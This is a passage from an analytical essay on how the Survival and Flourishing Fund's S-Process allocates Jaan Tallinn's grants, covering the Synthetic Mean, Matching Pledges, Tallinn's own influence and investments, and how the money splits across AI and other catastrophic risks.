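6.25 (chips), 5 (pause), 4.75 (chips), 4.5 (pause), 4.5 (fairness), 4 (pause), 4 (fairness), 3.5 (pause), 3.5 (fairness), 3.25 (chips)

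| | Pause campaign | Chip verification | Fairness project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate budgets of $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| $1M by averaged values | $400,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

Separate budgets favor an applicant that one person ranks above the other things they could fund. B's contempt for the pause campaign doesn't reduce its grant, because A can fund it without B's permission. Averaging favors a shared second choice, since moderate support from both sides adds up. In this example, the extra $200,000 for chip verification comes entirely out of the money for fairness.

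If A valued the first step on chip verification at 5.5 instead of 8.5, with the same decline afterwards, separate budgets would give chip verification nothing, even though both evaluators would still think it worth funding. Averaging would give it $200,000.

SFF says that the S-Process generally favours funding things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and that the resulting grants don't especially represent the group's average opinion. However, what matters is how excited the Recommender is compared with their other options, and they need enough money to act on it. If the Funder trusted A more and gave $700,000 of the $1M to A and $300,000 to B, the pause campaign would get $500,000, chip verification $200,000 and fairness $300,000, even if nobody changed a curve.

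An unpopular cause, such as an AI pause, can get substantial money if one Recommender puts it first, and so can a cause that Tallinn wouldn't have chosen. A remedy that every Recommender considers sensible but none puts first might get too little.

The rule can also reward a Recommender for hiding his interest in an applicant. Suppose two Recommenders rank the same applicant first, and it can use $200,000. If they take turns, each pays $100,000. If one hides his interest, the other pays the full $200,000, leaving the one who hid it an extra $100,000 for his next favourite. Zvi noticed many such opportunities in 2021, though he thought that he and his colleagues mostly resisted them. They could see one another's numbers and had to argue for their own, and anyone who went too far risked a smaller budget and no invitation to the next round.

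### The Synthetic Mean Recommender

By 2024, SFF had added some averaging through the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator with its own budget whose curves are the average of everyone else's. In 2025 it accounted for $3.58M, about 10% of the total recommended, so most of the money still followed the champion rule. That year's round had twelve human Recommenders, with six in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. An applicant's total is the sum of what the three tracks and the Synthetic Mean give it.

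Averaging makes the units matter again. If B in the example had written every number ten times larger, B's own spending would stay the same, but a plain average would give $700,000 to fairness, $300,000 to chip verification and nothing to the pause campaign. The software must therefore rescale the curves. SFF says that it weights them to give each Recommender equal influence, but doesn't say how. It could, for example, equalise everyone's highest value or the total area under everyone's curves, and the two methods would favour different applicants.

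The Synthetic Mean can also free up other evaluators' money. In the earlier example, two evaluators had $500,000 each. If a Synthetic Mean with $200,000 spends after they have finished, it gives everything to chip verification, which ends up with $300,000. If it takes turns with them from the start, it pays for the first two steps on chip verification, and A no longer wants to fund the third, so A spends that $100,000 on the pause campaign instead. The final amounts are $500,000 for the pause campaign, $200,000 for chip verification and $500,000 for fairness, so $100,000 of the Synthetic Mean's $200,000 has in effect gone to A's favourite. The second version seems closer to SFF's description of Recommenders taking turns, though SFF doesn't say when the simulated one gets its turn.

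This makes individual figures in SFF's results hard to interpret. In 2025, FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the Synthetic Mean, which is roughly what one would expect for an applicant that many people like and few put first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got 97% of its $1.6M from the Freedom Track and nothing from the Synthetic Mean. It looks as if one or more people championed it, but the average Recommender may also have valued it and thought that, after so much from the Freedom Track, another dollar would be more useful elsewhere.

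Under separate budgets, a Recommender can ignore most applicants and trust that someone else will look at them. The Synthetic Mean uses everyone's numbers for every applicant, and Zvi said this was why he rated even those he had no intention of funding.

### The boost for a Matching Pledge

Since 2025, applicants have been able to take some or all of their money as a Matching Pledge. The applicant chooses a rate between 0.25x and 4x and a deadline. At 1x, Tallinn pays one dollar for each dollar that the applicant raises from others. At 0.25x he pays 25 cents. To claim a pledge in full, an applicant must raise

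outside donations = pledge ÷ rate

FAR AI accepted a pledge of $719,000 at a rate of 0.25x, so it needed to raise about $2.9M to claim it in full. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose 3x and needed to raise $90,000 to claim $270,000. Of the 29 pledges in 2025, 22 had a rate of 1x.

Applicants who accept a pledge get a boost to their evaluations. SFF says that the algorithm takes into account the impact of the outside money needed to claim it, but doesn't give the formula. As a rough guide, suppose the software gave the pledge full credit for every outside dollar and treated all dollars as equally useful. Each dollar from Tallinn would then count as

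1 + 1 ÷ rate

dollars, which is 1.25 at a rate of 4x, 2 at 1x and 5 at 0.25x. This would be far too generous, since some of those donors would have given anyway or would have given to something just as good. The real boost is presumably smaller, but it probably also grows as the rate falls. Some of FAR AI's success with the Synthetic Mean might be due to its low rate, because a boost of this kind would raise its value in everyone's eyes at once.

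The boost favours applicants with other donors to ask, which might put more radical groups at a disadvantage. One such group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still received the largest pledge of 2025, $1.39M at 1x.

### What can the other Recommenders do about a bad grant?

A Recommender who thinks a project is harmful can try to talk its champion out of funding it, but no number he enters for it will reduce what the champion gives. In the example, B's value for the pause campaign is zero whether B finds it pointless or dangerous.

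Afterwards, Recommenders can publicly disendorse a grant. SFF then prints an asterisk next to the recipient's name, or two if two or more Recommenders object. In 2025, a company called Ovelle Bio had two asterisks and a recommendation of $667,000, and Zig Zag Technology had one asterisk and $30,000. No grants had asterisks in the second half of 2023. The asterisk warns readers but doesn't take money away. Even the Synthetic Mean's allocation to Ovelle Bio was $108,000, so the other Recommenders must have favored it enough to outweigh whatever the objectors entered.

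At the start of the 2021 round, a single Recommender who objected to a grant could keep it off the public list, although the Funders would still pay it. Zvi would have felt obliged to do this to one organisation, because once he had the right to object, people would take his silence for approval. The Recommenders unanimously gave up the right so that SFF could publish all the grants without implying that everyone endorsed them.

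### What Zvi saw in 2021

Zvi was one of six Recommenders in the second half of 2021, and he later wrote a long account of how the round's rules worked and what they encouraged applicants to do. It's one person's view, and he was a critic of effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible with one's money and time. Many applicants belonged to that movement. But he took part in the whole process and had only praise for his colleagues' honesty, so his complaints are mostly about the rules.

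That round had more money than good projects to fund. Any one Recommender with the whole budget would have returned a large part of it. Together they spent almost all of it, because each found a few projects the others had missed. An applicant therefore needed somebody to think the project was better than nothing, but didn't really need a passionate champion. After that, the size of the grant depended largely on how much money the applicant could plausibly use.

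This led to his most striking advice, which was to ask for a lot of money. In 2021 a Recommender could set only three things for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which further money became useless, and how much the curve between them bent. By default it was a straight line:

*v*(*x*) = *v*₀ × (1 − *x*/*X*)

where *v*₀ is the value of the first dollar and *X* is the last useful amount. Suppose that *v*₀ is 10 and that the Recommender stops at a value of 5, because other applicants are better below that. The applicant then gets exactly half of *X*. If it has persuaded the Recommender that it could use $100,000, it gets $50,000. If it has persuaded the Recommender that it could use $1M, it gets $500,000, although its first dollar is no more valuable than before. A Recommender could correct for this by bending the curve sharply, but Zvi felt that this was a hack, and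 he didn't think people corrected for it nearly enough.

Zvi's other advice was about how busy people judge strangers. It helped to have a familiar kind of impact story, to look competent, and to know insiders, but not so well that they had to recuse themselves. Zvi had to stay out of the decision on Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, and thought this cost it a decent amount of money. It also helped to avoid making people uneasy. One organisation probably lost a substantial sum because it based its impact claims on a calculation that some Recommenders thought invalid, and didn't correct the claims when somebody pointed this out.

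Zvi worried that all this rewarded small, safe, easily described achievements over ambitious projects that would probably fail. By his count, more than half of the money went to organisations with explicit effective altruism branding, even though SFF has no formal connection with the movement. This is a reason for caution about the champion rule, because six people with separate budgets don't give an applicant six independent chances if they have the same friends and read the same things.

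He also thought that one enthusiast could too easily fund something that the rest of the group considered harmful. For example, Zvi's first instinct was that Ought, a non-profit that used language models to help researchers, would do net harm by speeding up shallow research more than real thinking. Under the rules, his doubts mattered only as long as he was prepared to argue about them. After hearing a different explanation of Ought's purpose, he was unsure enough to stop trying to prevent others from funding it, but he never became keen enough to fund it himself.

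He suggested letting Recommenders enter negative numbers, visible to everyone, for harmful projects. He also suggested that the process first fund applicants that most Recommenders would support if each were spending the whole budget alone, so that nobody had to use their own share on an obvious choice. His other suggestion was to pay assistants to investigate the applicants before the Recommenders start.

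### Which rules have changed since

SFF has fixed the problem with the curves. By 2024, Recommenders could build each curve from several straight pieces, so they could put a very high value on an applicant's first $100,000 and almost none on anything after that. This was useful because applicants seemed to have taken Zvi's advice. Many asked for far more than they had ever spent and told neat stories with respectable connections. Zvi revised his ratings to reward modest requests, and he knew of at least one Recommender with whom a large request had backfired. He still guessed that applicants would do better by asking for somewhat more, but he thought the advantage was smaller than in 2021.

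The separate tracks, the Synthetic Mean and the requirement to get a Speculation Grant first are also new since 2021. Zvi thought the Speculation Grant requirement greatly raised the quality of what Recommenders had to read. The Synthetic Mean partly does what he suggested for obvious choices, since it counts how many people like an applicant, but it doesn't fund the consensus choices before individuals start spending. SFF's descriptions of the current process don't mention negative numbers.

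The biggest change was the increase in competition. The 2024 round had more than twice as many applications as the 2021 round, with better projects and larger budgets, and Zvi couldn't fund everything even in his top category. Recommenders still took turns giving $1,000, as in 2021, but this rule now had harsher effects. Recommenders work their way down to their second and third choices when money is plentiful. If A and B in the example had $1M each, chip verification would get at least $300,000 instead of $100,000. But if money is scarce, Recommenders stop near the top of their lists, and an applicant that nobody puts first may get nothing.

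Recommenders also had no more time than before. Zvi was most confident when someone he trusted worked on a project or vouched for it, or when he could check an impressive result himself. He agreed that this favours insiders, tried to correct for it, and doubted he had done enough. He thought outsiders should still apply, because an application takes so little effort compared with the money it might bring in.

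## What does Tallinn still decide himself?

Tallinn can influence an S-Process round without rating charities himself. He helps choose the evaluators, tells them what he cares about, sets how much money each can direct, and can change the result at the end. He also gives away a lot of money outside the rounds.

### Choosing the evaluators

In 2021 Tallinn largely picked the Recommenders himself. According to Zvi, he took some input from the other Funders and asked people he thought would be good at the job whether they wanted it. He then chose the final group using several rules of thumb and some randomness, aiming for different perspectives and a mix of new and returning members. The randomness makes it only somewhat harder to fill a panel with allies, because he had also chosen everyone in the pool.

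He may have less control over this now. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says it draws up a list of candidates "in collaboration with our Funders" and then invites people. For the Theme Rounds, it says the organisers will select specialists. Tallinn still has a say, but SFF doesn't explain whether he can veto a candidate or insist on one.

Tallinn shares the choice of Speculators with SFF's advisers. He invited at least one, Aaronson, himself, but SFF doesn't publish who chose the others. The advisers also have some ties to Tallinn. When BERI announced that it would stop making grants with his money, it expected Critch to keep advising him independently.

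Almost every application needs a Speculator's approval to enter the round, but approval from any one Speculator is enough. By choosing the Speculators, Tallinn could therefore easily get a cause he likes into the round, but he could keep out a cause he dislikes only if every Speculator turned it down.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it designed the S-Process to give Recommenders "a lot of freedom and autonomy", so they can depart from Tallinn's written priorities. Those priorities are broader than the six restrictions on AI. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* also lists constructive aims, such as AI for healthcare and safety controls built into hardware.

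Recommenders seem to use their freedom. In 2025 the Main Track recommended $1.42M for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from buying the ingredients of a dangerous virus. This makes sense for a fund concerned with survival, but it's hard to fit under any of the priorities in the *Bulletin*. Tallinn didn't block the grant, and SFF's grants list has SecureDNA at the full $1.5M recommended across all tracks.

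### How much money each evaluator gets

Tallinn can influence grants more strongly through the curves that set each Recommender's budget. He can adjust them during the round, while the software shows which grants would result. He could look at what each Recommender wants to fund and move money towards those whose choices he prefers, without overruling anyone.

The 2025 totals suggest he trusted some people with far more money than others. The last column is each track's total divided by its number of Recommenders.

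| Track | Recommenders | Forecast | Amount directed | Average per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main | 6 | $6M to $12M | $14.97M | $2.5M |
| Freedom | 3 | $2M to $4M | $13.99M | $4.7M |
| Fairness | 3 | $2M to $4M | $1.8M | $0.6M |

On average, a Freedom Track Recommender directed almost eight times as much as a Fairness Track Recommender, although SFF had forecast the same range for both tracks. In the 2021 round, the highest individual amount was only about twice the lowest. Tallinn might have liked the Freedom panel's choices, or he might have already trusted its members. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names Zvi and Nell Watson as Freedom Track Recommenders, and both served on that track again in 2025. But Irene Solaiman also returned to the Fairness Track, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The Fairness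 panel may also have left money unspent, or Tallinn's final adjustments may account for some of the gap.

The 2026 round gives another hint, because Moskovitz's money went to many of the same applicants. If the amounts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list follow the order of the donors' names, Tallinn gave Oath Technologies $2.73M and Moskovitz gave it $0.24M, while Lightcone Infrastructure got $0.67M from Tallinn, mostly as a Matching Pledge, and $3.01M from Moskovitz. METR got $2.2M from Tallinn, also mostly as a pledge, and nothing from Moskovitz.

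If both donors relied on the same Recommenders, these differences must come from the donors' side of the process. They may not reflect different preferences, though, because the two men might have divided the applicants between them to avoid paying twice, or Moskovitz might already support METR in some other way.

Tallinn also decides how much money to provide in total. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund published recommendations beyond what he was willing to fund, hoping other donors would pay for them. If he had provided more, the process could have continued to less urgent grants.

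### Changing the result

After the simulation ends, the Funder can still make final adjustments. SFF confirms that its rules allowed this in the second round of 2023 and in 2025, but it doesn't list any changes, so outsiders can't tell whether Tallinn made any. SFF's 2025 results have no separate entry for him, so either he changed nothing or SFF included his changes in the other figures. SFF's later list shows the same total for each 2025 recipient as the announcement did, so he doesn't seem to have changed any amounts afterward.

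Tallinn can also let a recommended grant fail by not paying it. SFF warns that some recommendations might not go through if they are too difficult or time-consuming for him to finalise. The warning is presumably about paperwork, and SFF reports no case of him refusing to fund a project because he disliked it.

Funders can also make grants that the S-Process as a whole did not endorse, and Tallinn has done something close to this at least once. In 2023 he gave $1M to the physicist Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the Recommenders later arrived at $223,000 for the same group. SFF calls Tallinn's grant unilateral and let it replace the smaller amount. But he made the gift before the round ended, so he wasn't overruling a decision he had already seen.

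### The Initiative Committee

Tallinn has more direct influence on the Initiative Committee. He and Critch wrote its priorities, with input from others, and he takes part in its discussions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't explain who appoints the anonymous voters or whether Tallinn could fund something they voted down.

The committee's 28 listed grants for 2024 total $16.6M, all of it Tallinn's money. About 70% went to six recipients, counting the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund as one.

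| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal | $4.0M | its Safe AI for Humanity programme |
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | $2.3M | mostly general support |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1.92M | mostly general support, with $0.2M for chip prototypes |
| HitRecord, a media company | $1.2M | general support of its AI safety project |
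| Signal Foundation, which supports the encrypted messaging app | $1.0M | general support |
| Collective Intelligence Project | $1.0M | general support, half of it for a project on global representation |

The committee's average grant was about $590,000, compared with roughly $250,000 in that year's general S-Process round. More than a third of its money went to groups that the Recommenders also supported in the general round, including the Center for AI Safety, Lightcone and Longview Philanthropy. It also funded Signal, HitRecord and the statistics website Our World in Data, which received nothing from the general round, perhaps because they never applied. A committee that approaches organisations itself can reach some that would never have asked for money.

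Four of the grants, totaling $0.9M, paid for prototypes of chips with built-in mechanisms for enforcing rules, and none was explicitly for a pause campaign. Some of the smaller grants have little obvious connection to extinction. The committee gave $75,000 to a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and $200,000 to Zvi as an unconditional gift in a year when he was also a Recommender.

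SFF lists no Initiative Committee grants for 2025 or 2026, but it warns that recent grants might be missing, so the committee could still be active.

### Lightspeed and direct gifts

The $9.62M from Lightspeed Grants that SFF added to its second round of 2023 is poor evidence of Tallinn's own preferences. He was Lightspeed's largest Funder, but it had its own group of Recommenders. Lightspeed decided its amounts first, and SFF took them into account to avoid overfunding applicants to both programmes. Lightspeed's grants ranged from $1,000 to $493,000 and included many small projects run by individuals, including one on vegan nutrition. Tallinn has since helped to fund Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in 2026. According to the *Bulletin*, Lightcone Commons also uses the S-Process, but aims for less paperwork and four rounds a year.

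Gifts that Tallinn chose himself would be a better comparison. In the forum discussion about his AI investments, he said that about half of his philanthropy isn't listed on SFF's page. In 2024 it was probably less than half, at least if one counts the Initiative Committee as listed. SFF's general round accounts for $19.9M of his money, his share of the chip round for $2.7M and the committee for $16.6M:

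$19.9M + $2.7M + $16.6M = $39.2M

Subtracting this from the $51M that Tallinn reported for that year leaves about $12M, or 23%. If the committee's grants are not subtracted, the remainder is about $28M, or 56%, which is much closer to "about half". He may therefore have been thinking only of the S-Process rounds, or of other years. Late payments could also raise or lower these figures.

Only two large direct gifts are documented well enough to compare: $1M to Tegmark's group at MIT, and earlier cryptocurrency gifts to Faculty AI worth about $750,000. Tallinn already had ties to both recipients, as he owned shares in Faculty and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark. The MIT money was general support for a research group, and neither gift paid for a pause campaign or hardware governance.

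The two gifts make it harder to assume that, without the Recommenders, all of his money would go to the measures he recommends in interviews, but they are too few to show what he would do with tens of millions of dollars a year. The Initiative Committee's list is a larger sample and suggests the same thing, though other people helped make those choices.

### Why invest in the companies he fears?

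Recommenders have no say in Tallinn's investments, so these investments need a separate assessment. They still matter to grantees because his giving depends partly on how well they perform. Semafor reported in 2023 that he had put more than $100M into more than 100 start-ups. It also reported that he offered to support OpenAI's safety research but put no money into the company, which conflicts with Kahn's description of him as an early backer.

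Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start his own company. That company was Anthropic, and Tallinn went on to lead its first large funding round, which raised $124M from investors including Moskovitz. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but he also saw that another competitor might speed up the race, and he called this "proliferation". He didn't take a seat on Anthropic's board. He wanted the seat to go to someone who shared his worries, and he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

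Tallinn describes his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. In the forum discussion, he gave three reasons for it:

- Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would probably have found ordinary venture capital without him.
- He can give more away when he is richer.
- The world needs his philanthropy more if AI advances quickly, which is also when shares in AI companies should be worth the most.

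On money, the first reason is about as strong as such a claim can be. Even his main critic in the discussion accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere. But Tallinn also thought the founders didn't want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their plans. If so, investors like him offered something that ordinary investors couldn't. He conceded that pointing to "aligned" investors might have helped Anthropic recruit its first employees.

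The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans and its views on safety. He also didn't want to be personally involved in something he thought increased the risk of extinction, and he feared that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour. These reasons apply even if somebody else would have supplied the money.

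Tallinn called the criticism fair after restating it in terms of functional decision theory, which holds that you should choose as if you were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. A single investor can say that his money makes no difference, but if every worried investor says so, together they may make a large difference. Tallinn noted that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute have followed much the same policy as he has, which makes this point harder to dismiss.

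Dai replied that this wasn't his argument. He suspected that people's decisions are too weakly connected for the theory to much affect what a human investor should do, and he relied more on common-sense ethics. If he is right about the weak connection, Tallinn can set aside the worry about other investors but still has to answer Dai's original objections.

The critic added that an investor may find it socially harder to speak out against a company later, and suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns before he invests. Tallinn replied that the problem of signalling approval "definitely gave me a pause" and that he had discussed it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around the time of the investment. He doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, though he accepts that the difference might not have shown up yet. He didn't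 take up the suggestion to publish his concerns.

Owning AI shares hasn't stopped Tallinn from voicing doubts in public. In 2023 he told Semafor that Anthropic was dealing with dangerous things and that he wasn't sure whether it, or anyone, should be. The subtler bias that Dai was worried about is harder to rule out. A long pause would probably lower the value of Tallinn's shares, so he has a financial reason to hope the policy he supports doesn't succeed too soon.

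When someone asked whether he had managed to take any profits out of Anthropic, Tallinn conceded that the difficulty of turning his holdings into cash is a big constraint on his giving, and that his policy "does not work too well" if powerful AI arrives very soon. This weakens his third reason. Fast progress makes the shares more valuable, but that only helps if he can sell them and grantees can use the money in time. He also cited liquidity and cryptocurrency prices when the critic asked why SFF's rounds weren't larger.

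## Which risks do the grants address?

About a fifth of the money in the 2026 Main Round went to organisations that work mainly on keeping AI under human control. Roughly half went to AI policy, computer security, forecasting, training and similar work, which may address several dangers. Less than 3% went to preventing biological disasters, and slightly more went to extending human life.

These shares come from adding up the 115 grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists for the round, which include Moskovitz's money as well as Tallinn's. The list gives names and amounts but doesn't classify the grants, so the shares depend on how one sorts them.

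### A rule for sorting the grants

Each grant counts once, under the risk the organisation mainly works on, judging by its name, the purpose SFF lists and what is widely known about its work. Grants to organisations that work on several risks, or mostly help other people work on them, go into a shared group. The examples below are from the 2025 round, which had 88 grants.

- Loss of control covers research on making AI systems safe and campaigns about AI that people can't stop. It has 14 grants: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Palisade Research, FAR AI, ACS Research, METR, Timaeus, a group at the University of Toronto, and seven grants to small theoretical projects (two for AFFINE, and one each for CORAL, the Eisenstat Research Program, David Lorell, James Payor and John Wentworth).
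- AI policy, oversight and security covers think tanks, lawyers, standards, support for whistleblowers and secure hardware. These 30 grants could reduce the risk of losing control, of misuse or of concentrated power.
- Support for the field covers forecasting, training, journalism and places where researchers meet, online or in person. There are 15 of these.
- Biological risks has three grants: SecureDNA, SecureBio and Panoplia Laboratories.
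- Concentrated power and unfairness also has three: the AI & Democracy Foundation, the Plurality Institute and a responsible AI lab at Cornell University.
- Other catastrophes has only one, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people if a disaster such as a nuclear war ruins harvests.
- Fertility and longevity has two, Ovelle Bio and the Vitalism Charity Project.
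- The remaining 20 are mixed or unclear. Some of these organisations have very broad interests, and others have names like Medronho or Augur that reveal nothing about what they do.

Someone who knows the grantees better would probably move some of these grants to other groups, especially those in the last one. The results below use the same rule for all three years. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are recommended amounts, and the split for 2026 again relies on the order of the donors' names.

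| Group | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, Tallinn | 2026, Moskovitz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | $2.53M (13%) | $6.96M (20%) | $6.35M (19%) | $7.44M (26%) |
| AI policy, oversight and security | $8.36M (44%) | $13.23M (39%) | $10.22M (30%) | $8.75M (30%) |
| Support for the field | $4.04M (21%) | $7.34M (21%) | $6.97M (20%) | $5.45M (19%) |
| Biological risks | $0.46M (2%) | $2.31M (7%) | $0.06M (0.2%) | $1.56M (5%) |
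| Concentrated power and unfairness | $1.33M (7%) | $0.47M (1%) | $1.01M (3%) | none |
| Other catastrophes | $0.72M (4%) | $0.03M (0.1%) | $0.11M (0.3%) | $0.56M (2%) |
| Fertility and longevity | none | $0.89M (3%) | $0.20M (1%) | $1.91M (7%) |
| Mixed or unclear | $1.57M (8%) | $3.11M (9%) | $9.19M (27%) | $3.37M (12%) |
| Total | $19.01M | $34.33M | $34.10M | $29.03M |

The 2024 column leaves out a separate round for AI chip safeguards, in which the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $4.1M. Adding that to the policy and security group would raise the group's 2024 share from 44% to about 54%. The 2026 columns leave out the three Theme Rounds.

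### Two hard cases

The AI Futures Project received the largest grant of 2025, $2.04M. It wrote *AI 2027*, the forecast that Tallinn supported. Forecasting helps people prepare for advanced AI whichever risk concerns them, so the table counts the grant as support for the field. But *AI 2027* has one ending in which AI kills everyone and another in which a small committee has enormous power over obedient AI systems. A reader could reasonably classify the grant under loss of control or, less easily, under concentrated power. Moving it to loss of control would raise that group's share of the 2025 round from 20% to 26%.

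The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank that advises on AI, biological risks and how governments handle extreme risks in general. Its grant is in the policy group because no single risk dominates its work. With the Centre in that group, the table shows money for biological risks growing fivefold from 2024 to 2025. The Centre received $1.08M in 2024 and $0.57M in 2025. If it were counted as a biosecurity organisation in both years, the total for biological risks would less than double, from $1.54M to $2.88M.

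### How wide are the ranges?

One can get a range for each risk by first counting only the clear cases and then adding the shared grants that might fit. For 2025 this gives:

| Risk | Clear cases only | With shared grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | $7.0M (20%) | $27.5M (80%) |
| Misuse, including biological weapons | $2.3M (7%) | $15.5M (45%) |
| Concentrated power and unfairness | $0.5M (1%) | $13.7M (40%) |
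| Other catastrophes | $0.03M (0.1%) | $1.0M (3%) |

The upper figure for loss of control adds all the policy grants and all the support for the field. The upper figures for misuse and for concentrated power add only the policy grants. The upper figure for other catastrophes adds the grants to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works on international governance. None of the upper figures includes the mixed group. Many of the same dollars appear in several upper figures, so the figures add up to far more than 100%.

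The share of grant money that addresses loss of control is probably well above 20%, since many of the policy and training organisations exist because their founders worry about that risk. It is unlikely to be as high as 80%, because that would require every policy and training organisation to spend its grant only on loss of control.

The share of funding that addresses concentrated power and unfairness is much larger when measured by applicants' own descriptions of their work. Applicants could flag their work as relevant to freedom, fairness or both. In its call for 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes the freedom aim as avoiding concentrations of authority in governments, companies or elsewhere, and the fairness aim as using AI "to empower the disempowered". In 2025, according to the fund, $10.71M went to applications with both flags, $3.6M to those with only the fairness flag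 and $1.11M to those with only the freedom flag. Together they received $15.42M, or 45% of the round, compared with 1% for organisations that clearly specialise in these problems.

The 45% is probably too high, because applicants lose nothing by flagging an application and might attract an extra group of evaluators. A group that studies how to stop AI from deceiving its developers can truthfully say that its work protects human freedom. But the 1% is surely too low, because much of AI policy is about who gets to control powerful systems, and an organisation can care a lot about this without mentioning it in its name.

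### The largest grants

Eight organisations received recommendations for more than $1M each in 2025, totalling $11.3M, or a third of the round. In 2026, seven received more than $1M each from Tallinn, totalling $11.4M, or a third of his funding that year.

| 2025 | Amount | 2026, Tallinn only | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project | $2.04M | Oath Technologies | $2.73M |
| AI Policy Institute | $1.64M | METR | $2.20M |
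| MIRI | $1.61M | Atlas Computing | $2.05M |
| SecureDNA | $1.50M | AI Futures Project | $1.31M |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1.31M | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1.08M |
| Palisade Research | $1.13M | Foresight Institute | $1.06M |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $1.02M | PauseAI Global | $1.02M |
| PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligence) | $1.01M | | |

The eight recipients in 2025 do different kinds of work. The AI Policy Institute polls Americans about AI and promotes policy. MIRI has moved from mathematical research towards arguing that nobody should build superintelligence. Palisade demonstrates dangerous behaviour in current AI systems. RAND's centre studies AI and national security, including the theft of models. PIBBSS brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety.

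Only the AI Futures Project is in both columns. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended just three grants above $1M, to the Center for AI Safety, its Action Fund and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. None of them reached $1M in 2025. MIRI's funding rose from $54,000 in 2024 to $1.61M in 2025. It isn't listed as a grantee in 2026, although it receives money on behalf of two other projects. The AI Policy Institute and RAND are also missing from the 2026 list.

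It's risky to read much into a change from one round to the next. The share for loss of control rose by seven percentage points between 2024 and 2025, but without MIRI it would have risen by only about three points. A grantee can also be missing from a later round because it didn't apply, because it found money elsewhere, or because SFF's list is still incomplete.

The grant to Oath Technologies has a similar effect on the 2026 figures. SFF's entry gives the organization's name, the amount and the charity that receives the money on its behalf, but doesn't describe its work, so the grant is in the unclear group. If the grant belongs with policy, oversight and security, that group's share of Tallinn's money rises from 30% to 38%, about the same as in 2025.

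The unclear group would still be larger than before, at 19% of Tallinn's money. Some grants are in this group only because the names are unfamiliar. Others appear to have little to do with any catastrophe, including $295,000 for the Institute for Family Studies, $250,000 for Pronomos Capital's work on self-governing jurisdictions and $70,000 for the Earth Species Project, which studies how animals communicate.

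### Where the figure of 86% comes from

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a forum post by JuanGarcia (2025), gives 86% as the share of SFF's money that goes to AI safety. A machine-written wiki copied the figure and wrongly labelled it SFF's "Market Share", although the post didn't compare SFF with other funders.

The post itself is careful. JuanGarcia looked at the grantees' websites and gave each organisation one or two cause areas. For every area he then calculated a minimum, from organisations that he was confident worked mainly on it, and a maximum, which added the full grants of those that might have been funded for it. His best guess was the average of the two:

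(28.17 + 30.62) ÷ 2 ≈ $29.40M for AI

This is 86% of his total, with a range from 82% to 89%. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* gives a total of $34.23M, which is $103,000 less than the sum of SFF's table. Forethought Research received exactly $103,000, so he may have left that grant out by accident, but the omission would hardly affect the result.

The share calculated from SFF's table is similar. The groups for loss of control, policy, support for the field and concentrated power total $28.0M. That includes $0.75M for Metaculus, a forecasting site that covers many subjects besides AI. Excluding Metaculus gives a share of 79%, while including both it and the whole mixed group gives 91%. JuanGarcia's 86% falls within this range and has the advantage that he checked the websites.

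The 86% that goes to AI grants covers very different risks, and only part of it is for preventing extinction by AI. It includes grants to MIRI, which expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and to a lab that studies whether AI treats people fairly.

JuanGarcia also had the impression that SFF used to fund work on a wider range of risks, including nuclear war and preparation for disasters of all kinds, before advances in AI pushed these aside. He hadn't analysed the earlier years in the same depth. The figures for catastrophes other than AI fit his impression, at least between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 work on them received $0.72M, most of it for Global Shield, which lobbies governments to prepare for every kind of global catastrophe. In 2025 the only recipient was ALLFED, with $30,000. ALLFED received $673,000 in 2026, but Moskovitz provided $562,000 of that.

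### Biological risks

The 2025 round recommended $2.31M for biological risks. The DNA-screening organisation SecureDNA got $1.5M of this. SecureBio, a related organisation that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics, got $754,000, and Panoplia Laboratories, which develops drugs against viruses, got $60,000. JuanGarcia's estimate of $2.57M is close. His minimum equals the grants to SecureDNA and SecureBio, and his maximum equals those two grants plus the ones to Panoplia and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

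SecureDNA received $128,000 in 2024 and $692,000 in 2026, but only $30,000 of the 2026 money came from Tallinn. He also gave $31,000 to SecureBio, which received $896,000 from Moskovitz. Tallinn's spending on clearly biological work thus fell from $2.31M to $61,000 in one year.

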